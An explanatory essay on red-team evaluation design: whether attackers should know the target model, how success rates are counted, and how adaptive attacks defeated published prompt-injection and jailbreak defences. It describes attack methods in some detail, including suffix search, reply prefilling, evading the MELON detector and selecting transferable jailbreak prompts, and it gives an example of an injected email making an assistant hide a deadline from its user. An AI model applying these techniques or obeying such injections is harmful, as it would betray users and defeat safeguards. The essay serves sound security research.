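# Should red-team evaluations keep the target model secret from attackers?

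## What a red-team evaluation can hide from attackers

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, defines red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often by adversarial methods. Attackers try to make the system misbehave so that its owners learn of its weaknesses before anyone hostile does. These attackers may be hired specialists, members of the public competing for prizes, or programs that write and refine attacks on their own. Such tests have become regular events. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists repeated rounds, from late 2025 to August 2026, of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan.

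The organisers of a red-team evaluation have to decide what to tell the attackers. Suppose a lab is about to release a chat model and an email agent built on it that can read a user's inbox and send messages. The lab invites two hundred outsiders to attack both for three weeks. It might tell them which model they face and explain the filters around it. It might call the model "Model C" and let people chat with it under that alias. Or it might give them no access, have them build attacks on other models, and run the finished attacks itself after the three weeks. The percentages these designs produce would not mean the same thing.

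### Targets, attacks and success rates

The target is the model together with its defences, since an attacker has to get past both. The lab's test has two targets, the chat model behind its filters and the email agent behind its own. An "attacker" is a person or program trying to make the target misbehave in a test, and a "real attacker" is someone who does this outside a test. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls these goals, knowledge and capabilities. A threat model for the email agent might describe an attacker who wants a confidential file, knows that the victim uses this lab's agent, and can send the victim one email.

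A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a user might get a phishing email from a chat model that had declined to write one by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. The user is the attacker in this case. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is someone else, who plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent acts for the attacker, often harming the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Arena, describes a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent messages. Instructions planted in a spoofed marketing email make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which looks normal to the user.

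The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, so it depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Attackers in the Arena could try an attack in a chat and read the reply before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, which gives a success rate of 3.2% per chat, the unit they use, or 12.8% per submission.

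Repeated tries can raise the success rate much further. If each try works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K tries works is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) take p as 1% and K as 392, and get a 98% chance of at least one success. The 392 comes from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%, counting each harmful request once. The higher-scoring method drew 392 responses per request and kept the most promising, while the other drew one.

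Attackers who cannot reach the target can practise on a surrogate model, one they do have access to. In the lab's no-access design, an attacker might download a freely available model, find a jailbreak for it, and submit it. If the jailbreak also works on the lab's chat model, it has transferred. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), an account of a 2017 contest on image classifiers, reports that anywhere from a few per cent to almost all attacks transfer, depending on the models and the data.

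An adaptive attack is designed against the specific defence it faces. Say the lab's email agent wraps every incoming message in special markers to separate it from the user's instructions. An attacker who knows about the markers can adapt by writing a message to get around them, rather than pasting in last year's injection. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add in *The Attacker Moves Second* that, besides knowing the defence, a serious adaptive attacker spends considerable resources searching for an attack that works.

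### Four things the organisers can withhold

The lab can reveal or withhold at least four separate things, though people often talk about a "blind" test as if there were only one.

A red-team evaluation can hide the model's name. Attackers who know it can look up which jailbreaks worked on earlier versions, read the developer's documentation, and pick a closely related model as a surrogate.

An evaluation can also hide the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and architecture (the design they fit into). With these, an attacker can calculate how each small change to an input shifts the output and automate the search for an attack.

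An evaluation can also hide the defences around the model, such as input and output filters or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). It can reveal some details of these defences and withhold others. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant. The organisers explained how each defence worked and pointed attackers to the published papers, but withheld the system prompt, the exact markers around incoming mail, and the names of the tools the assistant could call.

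Finally, an evaluation can hide live feedback from queries. Query access means being allowed to send inputs to the target and see its outputs, and the amount of access can vary. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who see the model's numerical scores for every possible next word from attackers who see only the finished text. The LLMail-Inject organisers gave attackers less than either. Attackers never saw the assistant's output, but they did learn which stages of the attack had worked, such as whether the email had passed the filter.

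In practice, an evaluation can withhold some of these four and reveal others. The Arena gave every participant a different random set of aliases for the models, so attackers could query the models live without knowing their names. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers could also read the whole conversation leading up to the injection and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which is more than most real attackers would know. Conversely, if a company announces that its staff use the lab's email agent, an outsider knows which model to attack but can only send an email and hope it works. In the 2017 image contest, attackers could neither identify nor query the classifiers. They submitted programs, which the organisers ran against the classifiers.

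An evaluation can hide each of the items separately unless anyone can download the model. In that case, attackers who know the model's name can also get its weights and practice privately on a copy without limit.

The standard terms are coarser than this. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues extend the black-box category to systems with "deliberately obscured or misleading information", which is a fair description of "Model C". Kurakin and colleagues divide black-box attacks by whether the attacker can probe the model, a distinction worth keeping here.

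| Term | Model's name | Weights and architecture | Defences | Live queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Known | Known | Known | Unlimited, on a private copy |
| Grey-box | Usually known | Known in part | Known in part | Varies |
| Black-box with queries | Known or hidden | Hidden | Mostly hidden | Allowed |
| Black-box without queries | Known or hidden | Hidden | Mostly hidden | None |

The term "black-box" doesn't specify whether attackers know which model they are attacking, so two black-box tests can differ on the point in dispute. A target is disclosed if the attackers know which model it is and hidden if they don't, regardless of what other information or access they have.

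### Three purposes of a test

What the lab should withhold depends on what it wants to find out. Carlini and colleagues argued more generally in 2019 that the motive for an evaluation determines how to run it. Three motives matter here.

If the lab wants to estimate how badly its system can fail, it cannot rely on typical behaviour or random testing. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, while a determined attacker looks for exactly that failure. One successful attack shows that the failure exists. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticisms of success rates, because it does not require a rate. Handicapping the attackers makes the evaluation less useful for this purpose, because if they fail, the lab cannot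 tell whether the system was strong or the attackers lacked information.

A lab may instead want to rank its model against others. The absolute success rate then matters less than whether attackers and judges treated every model the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues show that judging alone can distort a comparison. In their worked example, attacks on two systems succeed half the time, and an automated judge correctly classifies about 80% of the responses from each. Its errors skew in different directions for the two systems, so on average it reports success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. Uneven effort by attackers can also distort a ranking. Name masking, which lets attackers query a live model under an alias, is meant to address this.

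In the third case, the evaluation tests the attack itself. A researcher claims to have a new jailbreak method, and organisers want to know whether it works in general or only on the model it was developed on. They can find out with a held-out target, a model they keep hidden during development and use only to score finished attacks. They also need a fair baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to an older chat model, Llama 2 7B. They tried each request 50 times at a setting that makes responses highly random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An 80% success rate under the same rules would therefore be weak evidence that an elaborate jailbreak method helps.

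In the 2017 contest, Kurakin and colleagues ranked 107 defences by average accuracy across all the attacks. The winner classified 95.3% of the altered images correctly on average, but only 11.8% under the attack that hurt it most. The defence with the best worst-case score, 53.6%, ranked 24th by average accuracy. The best choice therefore depended on whether average or worst-case accuracy mattered more.

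Much of the argument about secrecy comes from confusing two purposes of a test, ranking models and measuring the worst case. Suppose a lab tests its model alongside five rivals, all under aliases, and attackers succeed against its model in 3% of chats, the lowest rate of the six. The lab's marketing team announces that the model "resists 97% of attacks". A security researcher replies that the test was worthless because nobody had told the attackers about the filters. The marketing team is treating a ranking as a measure of the worst case. The researcher also confuses the two, because a test that reveals little about the worst case may still have ranked the six models well.

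### Other kinds of secrecy

A lab can decide separately what to hide during a test and what to hide in deployment. It could mask the model's name for a three-week test and print it on the product page the day after. It could also give testers information that it keeps from the public. The UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, has said that Anthropic and OpenAI gave its testers non-public tooling and details of their safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) adds that government teams had access to its systems at various stages of development.

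An organiser who hides a model's name during a competition is not relying on secrecy to protect anyone. Secrecy in deployment, by contrast, is meant as a defence. Vassilev and colleagues list limits on public information among the measures that may make attacks harder. Critics call reliance on such limits security through obscurity, and it conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is known. The fair objection to hiding the target in an evaluation is that it may make the results misleading.

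Hiding the target from attackers is also different from hiding the test from developers. A lab that sees the test prompts in advance can train its model to refuse those particular prompts, which improves its score without making the model safer. The 2017 contest hid both the target and the test. Attackers did not know the classifiers, and no attacker or defender saw the 5,000 images the organisers used for the final scores. The Arena also hid the target from attackers, but after the competition Dziemian and colleagues deliberately gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models so that it could fix them.

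### Four positions

People who would tell attackers everything argue that a system looks safer than it is when attackers know too little about it. Others, mostly concerned with judging attack methods, think a method is proven only when it works on a target its inventors could not tune it to. Organisers who mask model names want attackers to query every model freely, regardless of its reputation, because otherwise a ranking partly measures which models people chose to attack. A fourth view is that attackers in a test should know what real attackers would know, because if they know more or less, the results don't reflect a real threat.

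## The case for telling attackers everything

The argument for telling attackers everything comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published an article on military ciphers. The telegraph had greatly increased the number of messages armies sent, and they needed ciphers that soldiers could use in the field, where the enemy might capture a codebook. Kerckhoffs proposed six rules, including that a cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands, and that correspondents should be able to memorise the key and change it at will.

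Those two rules confine the secret to the key, which is the easiest part to replace. An army that loses its key can pick a new one the same day, but if the enemy learns a cipher that was supposed to be secret, the army has to invent another and retrain everyone who uses it. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon summarized the principle as "the enemy knows the system", a working assumption for designers whether or not the enemy really does find out. The security researcher Steven Bellovin recalled hearing from a former official of the US National Security Agency that people there routinely assumed the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin.

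Carlini and colleagues applied the principle to machine learning in 2019, in work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model misread them. Many developers were testing their defences with off-the-shelf attacks that took no account of the defence. Carlini and colleagues argued that nobody can reasonably expect a defence algorithm to stay secret, even if attackers never see the model's weights. They saw no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, since holding off such attackers is the bare minimum for a defence and is no evidence that it will hold off later ones. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) adds the practical point that developers often publish their detectors' code, and that attackers can infer or steal what developers keep back.

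### When a secret is legitimate

Kerckhoffs's principle allows secret keys, so Carlini and colleagues give two conditions that a secret should generally meet. It should be easy to replace, meaning that the defender can efficiently generate a new one after a leak, and impossible to extract, meaning that attackers who query the system learn nothing about it from the answers. Random numbers that a classifier draws afresh for each input meet both conditions. If the developer instead adds the same random vector to every output, an attacker who can predict the original output can extract the vector by subtraction.

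The lab's email agent puts markers around incoming mail, and whether the lab can safely explain the scheme to attackers depends on how the markers are generated. If the software generates a new random marker for each message, attackers can know the whole scheme and still be unable to guess the next marker. A marker reused for every message is easy to change after a leak, but an attacker might get the agent to repeat it.

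A model's identity makes a worse secret. The organisers can rename "Model C" as "Model F" in a minute, but the secret is that Model C is this lab's model. Once attackers know that, the lab can restore secrecy only by putting a different model behind the alias. Identity also looks hard to protect from attackers with query access, because they receive text that the model wrote. Its style, its knowledge and the way it refuses requests are all clues to which model it is. Attackers may not always identify the model from these clues, but the condition is that queries reveal nothing, and it is hard to see how a model could answer questions usefully and still meet it.

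Hiding the target model's name from attackers during a three-week test does not violate Kerckhoffs's principle, because the secrecy does not protect anyone. But the lab cannot count the attackers' ignorance as part of the model's security. If that ignorance lowered the attack success rate, the lab has to treat the rate as an underestimate of how often attackers who know the model would succeed.

### Why withholding information weakens the result

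Suppose the lab's attackers succeed against the email agent in 3% of attempts. The lab may not have hired the best attackers, so 3% is a lower bound on the success rate attackers can achieve. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about defenses when they say that adaptive attacks give an upper bound on robustness.

The effect of secrecy on this bound takes two steps to work out. Write s(I) for the highest success rate that any attacker with information I and a fixed budget could reach, and t for the rate that the test found. Leaving sampling error aside, the hired attackers cannot beat the best possible attacker, so t ≤ s(I). Now add some further information J. The best attacker can always ignore it, so s(I) ≤ s(I + J). Together these give

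t ≤ s(I) ≤ s(I + J).

A red team's measured success is a valid lower bound on what a fully informed attacker could do, whatever the organisers withhold. But withholding information about the target widens the gap between the two by an amount the organisers cannot determine from the red team's results. White-box robustness therefore implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse. It also follows that a successful attack on a hidden target counts for just as much as one on a disclosed target.

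The inequality applies to the best possible attacker, but actual attackers sometimes do worse with more information. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes an image classifier trained to resist a quick attack, which alters an image by a single step in the direction calculated from the model's weights to do the most damage. The classifier got 22% of unaltered images wrong. The quick attack raised that error rate to 26.6% when attackers used the classifier's own weights, and to 36.3% when they computed the attack on a different, undefended model and transferred it. The training had warped the classifier's behaviour close to each image, so the direction calculated from its weights was a bad one. Attackers who understood this took a small random step first, and raised the error rate to 64.8%.

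So the extra information helped only people who knew how to use it. Tramèr and colleagues advise researchers to test defences against both white-box and black-box attackers, which seems right even for someone who accepts the whole argument for disclosure. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes testing a prompt-injection defence this way. The attackers ranged from outsiders who saw only ordinary answers to an insider with as much information as possible, and the paper reports the best result any of them achieved.

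### The 2017 contest and the fate of its winner

The contest on image classifiers at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference, is the best-documented case of a defence that did well against attackers who knew nothing about it. Google Brain, then a Google AI research group, announced the contest in May 2017 and closed it on 1 October, after three optional practice rounds. Teams could enter a defended classifier or either of two types of attack, one to make classifiers give any wrong label and the other to force a particular wrong label. In the final round, Kurakin and colleagues received 107 defences, 91 attacks of the first type and 65 of the second.

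An attack program received images in batches of 100 and had 500 seconds to alter each batch. For each batch, the organisers limited changes to each colour value of each pixel to 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. They then ran every defence on the altered images and gave the defence a point for each image it labelled correctly. Attackers had no access to the defences, so they built their attacks on their own models and counted on the altered images fooling the defences too.

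A team from Tsinghua University won the defence track and both attack tracks. For the defence, the team distorted 20,000 images with attacks computed on many different models, then trained a neural network to remove the distortion before an image reached the classifier. The network had to clean the image well enough that the classifier responded to it internally as it would to the original, but did not have to restore every pixel. This denoiser was the defence that averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% against its worst attack, even though nobody in the contest could study it.

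The contest also allowed a rough comparison of one classifier before and after its release. The organisers had entered the classifier, built by Tramèr and colleagues, as a baseline. In the first practice round, while it was still unpublished, it came first of 70 entries with an average of 95.3%, ahead of the runner-up's 89.9%. Tramèr and colleagues then released it, which let anyone compute attacks directly on its weights. In the final round it averaged 77.3%, scored 1.9% against its worst attack, and finished 56th.

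Publication may not explain the whole drop, because attacks in general also improved from round to round and the final round used new images. Rivals also had a particular reason to target this classifier, since most of the top defences in the final round incorporated it. One of these was the defence with the best worst-case score, which randomly altered each image before passing it to the published classifier. Publication exposed the classifier to attack and also let other teams build a sturdier defence on top of it, and advocates of openness would cite both effects in support of their case.

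The following year, Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the winning denoiser using the code and weights that its developers had released. They used a standard method that repeatedly makes the small change to each pixel that would most increase the classifier's error, trimming anything over a set limit. They applied it unmodified to the denoiser and classifier together. With a limit of 4 steps out of 255, the strictest of the four in the contest, they reduced accuracy to 0% and could make the classifier give whatever wrong label they had picked every time.

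It was still reasonable to value a defence that worked only when attackers couldn't see the model. Kurakin and colleagues knew that denoising defences fail once the attacker is aware of them, but wrote that such a defence can still be effective in the black-box case, as the Tsinghua team had shown. Tramèr and colleagues called black-box security a "reasonable and more tractable goal" for deployed models. Their measurements suggest that a model could be trained to resist the transfer attacks of the time. Of 20 attacks computed on other models, the worst raised an undefended classifier's error rate from 19.6% to 44.4%. When they trained a classifier of the same design on altered images made using other models, the worst attack raised its error rate only from 20.2% to 27.0%, although attackers with its weights could still defeat it.

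The Tsinghua team acknowledged in their paper on the denoiser that its "white-box" attacks were "oblivious" ones, meaning that the attacker has the classifier but doesn't know there is a denoiser in front of it. Athalye and Carlini answered that security against oblivious attackers is not useful. Carlini had helped define that threat model in earlier work to show that some defences failed even against an extremely weak attacker. Any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Athalye and Carlini pointed out that even in the usual black-box threat model, the attacker knows about the defence and only its exact parameters are private.

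This refutes the case for assuming an oblivious attacker, but it is a weaker answer to Kurakin and colleagues. The attackers in their contest knew they faced defended classifiers, even if they had to guess how each one worked. Athalye and Carlini say that, in their experience, schemes that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones too, but they don't test the denoiser against black-box attacks in their note. The 95.3% was probably a fair average for the attacks that competing teams could write in 2017 without seeing the denoiser, but it was a very poor guide to what people could do once they had downloaded it.

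### What adaptive attacks did to language models

The history so far is mostly about hidden defences. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) provide some of the most relevant evidence on whether the model's identity matters too, in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They tested 50 harmful requests with an attack that could make thousands of tries, and counted a request as a success if GPT-4 rated a reply 10 out of 10 as a jailbreak. By this measure, they reached 100% on every model in their main comparison, including Llama 3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

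Andriushchenko and colleagues needed different attacks for different models. A hand-written template was enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the standard templates had a 0% success rate on the smallest Llama 2 chat model. Adding an automated search for a string to append to the request raised the rate to about half, and starting the search from strings that had worked on easier requests raised it to 100%. A model that its developers had trained to resist this sort of search was very sensitive to templates containing an example of the bad behaviour. The word probabilities that the search relies on were not available for the Claude models, but their programming interface let users write the opening of the model's reply, which was enough. The researchers conclude that "no single method can generalize across all target models".

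An attacker who knows the name of the target can go straight to the right variant. One who is told only that it is "Model C" has to try several variants or first work out which model it is. With plenty of queries, the uninformed attacker should eventually find the right variant, so knowing the name just saves effort. If each attacker gets only a handful of tries, knowing the name could decide the result. But Andriushchenko and colleagues didn't compare informed with uninformed attackers, so their work doesn't show how much difference the name makes.

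The main modern statement of the case is *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The title refers to the fact that attackers can study a defence after its developer has settled on it. They attacked 12 defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

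The 12 defences fall into four families:

- Three work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks off trusted text with special symbols, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds an instruction that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks.
- Three retrain the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Four are separate filters that screen text for attacks: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor.
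- Two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on the attacker not knowing something.

MetaSecAlign reported a 2% attack success rate on a fixed set of prompt injections, but new attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time. Their success rate was 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Data Sentinel reported missing almost no attacks, but the researchers bypassed it every time.

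The tests of defences that a developer can wrap around any model used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles simulated office and travel tasks. Each scenario pairs a user's task with something an attacker wants the agent to do. The automated attacker was a language model that generated injections and refined the most promising ones based on the agent's responses. In the table, a scenario counts as a success for the attacker if any of up to 800 queries worked. The fixed attack is a single injection that comes with the benchmark.

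| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
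| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The stock injection never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in three scenarios out of four. Anyone who added one of these defences and tested it with the stock injection would have seen a 0% attack success rate and might have credited the defence.

These figures don't isolate the value of information, because the adaptive attacker had feedback and hundreds of tries, while the fixed attack had neither. Repeated attempts alone can greatly increase an attacker's success. In results that Anthropic published for its model Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred (cited in Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*).

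Nasr and colleagues report results for attackers with and without knowledge of the defence in only one case, MELON. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a neutral request to summarise. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON flags the action as the result of an injection. On Llama 3.3 70B, the automated attacker succeeded in 76% of scenarios without knowing how MELON works. Given MELON's paper and implementation, it soon found injections that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%. Most of the attacker's success came from searching, but telling it about the defence cut the share of scenarios in which MELON held from 24% to 5%. The same comparison would be useful for the other 11 defences.

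Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest for human attackers, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They recommend that labs give human attackers details of any defences, but in their own contest they replaced the models' names with pseudonyms and didn't tell participants that defences might be present. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, and together they beat every challenge. On 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attacker attempted, people collectively succeeded in all of them and the automated attacker in 69%.

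These attackers evidently didn't need to know the target or its defences. That fact could be used to argue for hidden targets, but it does little to weaken the case for disclosure because, by the inequality above, attacks that succeed without information would also succeed with it. The contest would have misled people only if the participants had failed, and its success rates per submission show how easily that could have happened. In one challenge, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% worked with it. An organiser with fewer participants might have seen no successes and concluded that the problem was solved.

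### Replies since 2025

Many people who build defences now accept the standard. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims about language models. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) holds that a defence has to face an attacker who knows it and adapts to it. Some developers have run such tests and reported that their defences held.

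*AttriGuard* (2026) presents a defence that tries to work out whether the user's request or injected text caused an agent's action. Its developers attacked it with an automated method that took account of how the defence works, using up to 200 queries on each of 61 AgentDojo scenarios. The attack succeeded in four scenarios (6.56%) with a Gemini model and six (9.84%) with a Llama model. Raising the budget to 500 queries did not increase the Gemini figure, while several rival defences got much worse with the larger budget. However, the developers were attacking their own work, and Nasr and colleagues' results are a reason to wait for others to attack it before relying on these figures.

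Other defences leave the model unchanged and restrict what it can do. Nasr and colleagues left out some of these, including CaMeL, because the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, which would have blocked most of their attacks. Narisetty and colleagues object that this class of defences has never faced the kind of systematic, independent attack that broke the others. They began by testing Progent, which checks each action against explicit rules. With a small open model as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a hand-written attack designed to get round it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They describe this as one small data point, from a weak model and a single attack template, and they did not try an attack optimised with access to the model's weights.

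If results like these hold up under tougher tests, they will strengthen the case for disclosure. An attacker who has read Progent's rules still has to get a forbidden action past them, so its owners may lose little by explaining how it works, which is close to what Kerckhoffs wanted from a cipher.

### An attacker nobody may face

The inequality concerns what a fully informed attacker could do, but such an attacker may never target a given system. Outsiders who attack the lab's email agent won't normally have its system prompt, the weights of its filters, or thousands of free queries against an exact copy. The 0% that Athalye and Carlini measured applies to attackers who have the denoiser's weights. If its developers had never released those weights, it is unclear which attackers the figure would have applied to.

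Carlini and colleagues concede part of this. They write that someone who wants to stop spammers from fooling a particular filter, when the spammers cannot get at the underlying model, will run a very different evaluation from someone who wants the worst case for a self-driving car. Several designers of tests and defences have acted on that thought:

- *PubDef* (2023) assumes an attacker who has every public model for the same task but cannot practise on the target, as when a login system catches an intruder after one failed attempt.
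- *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an automated attacker that gets a limited number of black-box queries, in order to represent a realistic attacker.
- *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which generates attacks on AI agents, tells test designers not to give the attacker hidden prompts or internal defences.
- *Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026) takes a middle course, in which the attacker knows the general structure of the defence but not its private instructions.

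Shannon would say that designers should assume the worst because they cannot know what the enemy will find out. Cipher designers can work on that assumption because some public designs remain secure even after everyone has studied them. Defences for language models have not reached that standard. None of the 12 that Nasr and colleagues tested withstood their attacks. Defences can also make a model less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary AgentDojo tasks with no defence and 39% with the Protect AI filter. Nasr and colleagues still think that filters have some practical value because they block unsophisticated attacks. A lab that judges defences only against an all-knowing attacker may discard a filter that would have stopped most of the attackers who actually write to its email agent. It may also find that attacks succeed nearly 100% of the time against every option, which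 would not help it decide what to deploy.

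## The case for hidden targets when attack methods are judged

Suppose the lab also offers a prize for the best new jailbreak method. An entrant spends three months refining a method on the lab's chat model, until it gets harmful answers to 90% of a list of requests. The lab has learned that its model is weak, but not whether the method would work on anything else, including the lab's next model. People who compare attack methods mostly want to know whether a method works on other models, so they score each one on a held-out target, a model its inventors couldn't practise on.

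### How an attack overfits

Attacks are prone to overfitting, much like a student who memorises last year's exam paper, gets full marks on it and then fails this year's. For example, a program might search for a string to append to a harmful request. It starts with filler, changes one piece at a time, and keeps a change if the model becomes more likely to open its reply by agreeing. Some changes help because they exploit a weakness that many models share, such as a tendency to carry on in whatever style a text began. Others help only because of a quirk of this model's training, such as a rare word fragment that happens to make a refusal less likely. The program keeps both kinds because both raise its score, but a long search mostly finds quirks once it has used up the shared weaknesses.

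Suppose the finished attack works on 90 of 100 requests, 55 of them through shared weaknesses and 35 through quirks of the practice model. The 90% score doesn't show this split. If the organisers run the same 100 prompts on a held-out target that has the shared weaknesses but not the quirks, about 55 will work. The 35-point drop measures the overfitting, if the held-out target is otherwise as easy to attack as the practice model.

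*Claudini* (2026), a study of AI agents that design such search programs, measures overfitting fairly cleanly. The researchers tuned the settings of an existing search method, I-GCG, on the model Qwen 2.5 7B. They scored it by its loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to forcing the model to write a chosen text. Tuning cut the loss by 45% on Qwen, but the same settings cut it by only 18% on Llama 3 8B and 9% on Gemma 2 2B, two models not used in the tuning. Each percentage compares tuned and untuned settings on the same model, so differences in how hard the models are to attack can't easily explain the gap.

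*JailBound* (2026) reports a similar pattern for finished prompts. It compares two sets of prompts developed on Qwen 2.5 14B. The set from the most aggressive optimisation transferred less often to every other model in the comparison. On Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, its transfer rate was 34%, against 48% for the other set. The paper suggests overfitting to Qwen as a possible reason but doesn't test it.

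### Attacks that rely less on one model

An attacker with several surrogate models can search for changes that lower the average loss across all of them. Suppose one change lowers the loss by 1.0 on one of four surrogates and does nothing on the other three, so the average falls by 0.25. A second change lowers the loss by 0.4 on all four, so the average falls by 0.4 and the attacker chooses it. An attacker who had searched on only the surrogate where the first change worked would have chosen the first change instead.

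Momentum works within a single search. At each step the program calculates a direction g in which to change the input. Without momentum, it simply moves that way. With momentum, it moves along a running total:

m(t) = 0.9 × m(t − 1) + g(t)

With momentum, a push that recurs at every step grows to ten times its original size, while one that reverses at every step settles at about half. The usual explanation for why this helps attacks transfer to other models is that one model's quirks push the search in different directions from one point to the next, whereas weaknesses shared across models keep pushing in the same direction. The Tsinghua team that won both attack tracks of the 2017 image contest combined momentum with averaging over several models.

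Attackers can also produce prompts in bulk and keep the ones that work on several models. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, built the safety benchmark JBDistill this way. They ran four existing jailbreak methods on 200 harmful requests against four small open models. Then they ranked the prompts by how many of the four models each one broke, and kept the top 500. Those prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average against ten held-out models, compared with 53.1% for a random 500 from the same pool.

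An invented example illustrates why the selection helps so much. Suppose 10% of the prompts in a pool exploit shared weaknesses and work on any given model 90% of the time. The other 90% depend on the quirks of individual models and work on any given model 30% of the time, independently. Among prompts that broke one practice model, a quarter exploit shared weaknesses, so the group works on a new model 45% of the time. Among prompts that broke all four practice models, nine in ten exploit shared weaknesses, and the group works on a new model 84% of the time. Real quirks aren't independent, because developers train on much of the same text, but prompts that broke more practice models should still be more likely to work on a new one. Zhang and colleagues found that success on held-out models rose as they added practice models.

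They also checked whether the prompts exploited quirks of particular model families. When they rebuilt the benchmark without any Llama models, the success rate on Llama 3.1 70B barely changed, from 93.8% to 93.6%. But in the same check, the success rate was just 7.0% on a version of Llama 3 8B retrained with Circuit Breakers, a defence that Nasr and colleagues beat 100% of the time with attacks designed for it. Prompts chosen for generality can badly understate how weak a particular model is, which is a likely complaint from advocates of disclosure.

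### The Singapore challenge

Two Singaporean research bodies ran the Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs from July to September 2024. *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports its design and results, which makes the challenge one of the best-documented uses of a held-out language model in an attack contest.

In Track 1A, each team wrote one prompt for each of 50 harmful behaviours. The organisers ran the prompts unchanged on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and a model they kept secret. Another undisclosed model judged the replies. The attack success rate is the share of the 50 prompts that worked on a given model. The public leaderboard used only the two disclosed models. The final ranking used the harmonic mean of all three rates, which is three divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A low rate on any one model lowers the harmonic mean more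 than it lowers an ordinary average. For example, rates of 80%, 20% and 50% have an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 36%.

| Track 1A finalist | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Secret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAttack | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| ModelCrackers | 94% | 92% | 88% |
| ARedTeam | 88% | 84% | 90% |
| suibianwanwan | 82% | 84% | 86% |
| Safety_LLM_Astar | 84% | 84% | 80% |
| WangWang | 64% | 86% | 82% |
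| Chance | 60% | 88% | 84% |
| hacktech | 62% | 92% | 76% |
| ateam | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| STAIR | 68% | 72% | 62% |
| Average | 76.0% | 86.2% | 81.6% |

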